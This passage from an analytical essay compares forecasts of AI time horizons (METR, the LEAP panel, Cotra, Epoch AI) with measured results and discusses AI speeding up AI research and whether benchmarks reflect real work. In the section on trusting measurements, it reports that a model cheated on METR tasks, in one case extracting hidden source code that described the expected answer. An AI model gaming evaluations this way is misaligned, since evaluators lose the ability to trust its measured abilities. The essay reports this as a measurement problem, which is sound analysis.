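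The 12-hour estimate alone couldn't justify such a large change, because the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was no higher than the estimate for Opus 4.5. Cotra also looked at individual results. Of 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months.

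Cotra also suspected that horizons might stop being a useful measure for tasks this long. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long project splits into parts fairly easily. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, an AI system that can handle 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by delegating the pieces to copies of itself. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing up a project well is itself a long task.

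Faisal reports that by November, leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is the 50% horizon and a working week is 40 hours, the record had already reached Cotra's original 80th percentile. One result that high doesn't prove the forecast was bad, since one in five should land above the 80th percentile. Her revised guess may prove somewhat high, because GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, and 40 hours growing at METR's latest rate from then would reach about 85 by the end of December.

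### The expert panel's forecast for the end of 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) made a similar forecast about the 80% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (LEAP, 2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, and the median member of the public expected 3 hours.

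The experts' median forecast implies a 2.3-fold rise in a little over eight months, or a doubling every 7.1 months. This matches METR's long-run rate, which suggests that many of them used that rate but doesn't prove it. The record 80% time horizon had risen from 25 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 1.5 hours in April 2026, about the same length of time as the forecast covered. Adding the same amount again gives 2.6 hours, and multiplying by the same factor again gives 5.4 hours. The experts' median is between the two, as the forecast of someone who only partly compounded the growth would also be.

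On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The experts' forecasts implied that the record would not reach that level until early December.

Much of this error came from the starting figure. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, but METR needs at least a week or two to measure a model, so the panel saw a record that was already out of date or soon would be. If the panel had started from 3.1 hours and expected the same 2.3-fold rise, its forecast would have been about 7 hours. The AI Digest's respondents had the same problem with their starting figure when they forecast AI company revenue.

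A 50% horizon of 40 hours suggests an 80% horizon of about 8 hours if the ratio is still five to one. The ratio may have grown, because Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours when the 80% record was only 1.5 hours, a ratio of at least eight to one. At eight to one, the 80% horizon would be 5 hours. Both figures are well above the experts' 3.4 hours, and an up-to-date starting point would have removed most of the error without any change in the growth rate.

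### When the panel expected eight-hour tasks

The panel also predicted when an AI model would achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. These answers don't fit the same people's forecasts for the end of 2026. The table extends each group's year-end forecast both by repeating the growth factor and by adding the same number of hours.

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | 8 hours, if growth is exponential | 8 hours, on a straight line | Group's median date |
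|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | July 2028 | 2028 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | September 2028 | 2030 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | April 2029 | 2037 |

The superforecasters' date matches a linear extrapolation, and it is the strongest evidence of linear thinking in any forecast of time horizons. But it is also consistent with expecting the doubling time to lengthen from 7 months to about 15 after 2026.

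Linear thinking can't explain why the experts expected eight-hour tasks as late as mid-2030. Even a person who ignores compounding completely (α = 0 in Levy and Tasoff's model) would have expected them in 2028. To get from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in mid-2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to almost three years. The public's date is eight years later than the one a linear forecast gives.

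Exponential growth bias is even less likely because the panel made the opposite error from the one seen in Schonger and Sele's experiment with coronavirus infections. People in that experiment guessed far too low when they predicted a number but were correct when they predicted how long the growth would take. The panel matched the published trend when it predicted a number of hours, but when it predicted a date, the date was much later than the trend implied.

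A belief that growth would soon slow down explains the two answers better. Over eight months, even a forecaster who doubts the trend has little reason to depart from it, but over several years those doubts should affect the forecast more. Someone who thought growth was somewhat more likely than not to slow sharply after 2026 could answer 3.4 hours to one question and 2030 to the other without contradiction. The experts' other answers suggest that many of them expected a slowdown like this. Their median date for AI that outperforms strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, if it arrives this century, was 2050. If horizons doubled every seven months until then, they would grow roughly a trillionfold. However, the experts may also have thought that a long horizon on METR's tasks is weak evidence of ability in most occupations.

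The wording may have contributed too. A model with an 80% horizon of exactly eight hours succeeds less than 80% of the time on longer tasks, so "eight hours or more", read literally, sets a higher standard. The effect is limited, though, because the seven-month trend would still have given late 2028 if panellists had pictured 32-hour tasks. Reaching mid-2030 would have required tasks of about 200 hours. A panellist thinking of everyday software work instead of METR's tidy problems would have had a better reason for a late date, because AI does much worse on everyday work.

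LEAP also asked its panellists to give written reasons for their forecasts, which may make it possible to tell these explanations apart. Based on the forecasts alone, an expected slowdown best explains the experts' numbers, and we can't rule out that some of the superforecasters were thinking linearly.

### When progress sped up

A forecast can also be too low because the trend later accelerates. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration in four measures: METR's 50% horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index (which combines many benchmarks on one scale), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the results up to a certain date, checked how well each predicted the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

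Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. The best predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI used the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a straight line means exponential growth and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the old doubling time was seven months, growth two to three times as fast would shorten it to between 2.3 and 3.5 months.

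WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't been training their models for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change. The other three measures consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Several other upward-bending curves also predicted those three measures well, so the tests show that progress accelerated but not exactly how much.

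The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Their arrival could explain why earlier forecasts were too low for 2025 or later, such as the persuasion tournament's forecasts of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. It can't explain the misses on MATH and MMLU, which happened in 2022. Nor does it justify the forecasts made in 2026, because forecasters by then had more than a year of faster results to look at. METR had published its shorter doubling times almost three months before LEAP's survey opened. Cotra made her forecast two weeks before METR published them, but ryan_greenblatt had put the 2025 doubling time at about 135 days the previous August. At that rate, her median would have been about 39 hours.

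These forecasters gave too little weight to recent evidence that growth had sped up. One could call this the same error applied to the logarithm of the horizon, which they extended in a straight line while it was curving upwards. But it isn't exponential growth bias as psychologists define it, and the experiments on compounding used a constant growth rate, so they provide no evidence that people tend to overlook a rise in the growth rate.

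A second acceleration may have started at Anthropic in October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there in 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

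METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. This matters for forecasting because an acceleration caused by extra compute might soon end. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested this possibility for Mythos Preview, whose scores were far above the earlier trend, possibly because the model was unusually large.

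If AI is speeding up its own development, a forecast with a constant doubling time could fall short again. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to increase researchers' work to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from both more computing power and better methods, so for methods alone to double the overall pace, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and researchers' work. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to roughly tenfold because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

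Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, wrote that AI was improving faster than he had realised (Davidson 2026, *Updates from METR report*). He was less sure that the acceleration would lead to further acceleration, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later.

METR's public time horizons don't clearly show this second acceleration. The November doubling time of 3.6 months is slightly longer than the 89 days (about 2.9 months) that METR reported in January for models since 2024. The tasks changed between the two estimates, and an average over several years could hide a recent change, so the comparison is weak evidence against a speed-up across the industry. It is even weaker evidence against a speed-up at Anthropic, whose models account for only part of the trend.

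Another forecast that assumed exponential growth fell short even sooner. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* predicted that the time horizons of models that answer without writing out any reasoning would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Within months, the same researchers estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because the model had solved nearly all of their tasks, but even the bottom of their wider range, 8 minutes, is above the forecast for 2028.

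### How far to trust the measurements

METR's estimates for long tasks have wide error bars. In its January update, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. At the long-run rate of growth, that interval spans about 15 months of progress, and the interval for Opus 4.6 spans about two years. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest.

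METR's horizon estimates also depend on how it treats particular runs. In June 2026 it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating attempts. Accounting for failed human attempts makes a smaller difference. ErnestScribbler found that it would raise horizons by 28% to 47%, or three to four months of progress at the long-run rate.

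These problems make it risky to declare a forecast wrong based on one model. They affect the trend less, since an error that affects all models equally leaves the doubling time unchanged.

A deeper objection is that whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same increase in temperature. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty. The objection is sound for claims about capability itself, but LEAP and Cotra were forecasting the number that METR would publish, and that number did grow exponentially.

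### Forecasts that were too high

Forecasters who expected growth to accelerate have sometimes overshot. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before. One of its curves reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. A commenter pointed this out in tdo's thread after GPT-5 scored 25 minutes in August 2025. The record was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, and Mythos Preview hadn't reached four hours in May.

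Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing their use of reinforcement learning. GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes was less than a third of that. He concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than the historical rate.

*AI 2027* was too optimistic about time horizons in 2025, but Mowshowitz judges that METR's findings at Anthropic are several months ahead of the scenario's timeline for AI speeding up AI research.

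Forecasters who assumed exponential growth guessed too low when they relied on the long-run doubling time and too high when they expected it to shrink quickly. Correcting exponential growth bias would not have helped any of them, because they already accounted for compounding and the correction doesn't show which growth rate to use.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the charts themselves are misleading, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that Naam's real-world horizons at 80% success are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly 9 and 6 hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly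 between June and October than expected from those charts.

The chart-based figures are Naam's conversions from each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not METR's measurements, and the conversion adds uncertainty. His comparison also leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published similar data.

Another difficulty, which Naam lists among the objections he has received, is that nobody could complete some tasks as given. Suppose 15% of the requests inside a company are impossible, for example because the model lacks access to a file. To succeed on 80% of all requests, the model would need to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On a logistic curve where the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, this higher standard shortens the measured horizon by another factor of five. Impossible requests could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap, though probably not all of it.

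Other evidence supports a gap of some size. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. On METR's task of designing useful AI evaluations, Claude Opus 5.5 came closest. METR rated its work "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below.

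Naam's argument is a good reason not to read a 40-hour horizon as a week of ordinary office work. It doesn't excuse the low forecasts, which were predictions of benchmark results, but it may explain some of them. A forecaster who sees AI struggle with everyday tasks at work may doubt that benchmark scores can keep rising so fast, and so predict scores that are too low even if their view of the work is accurate.
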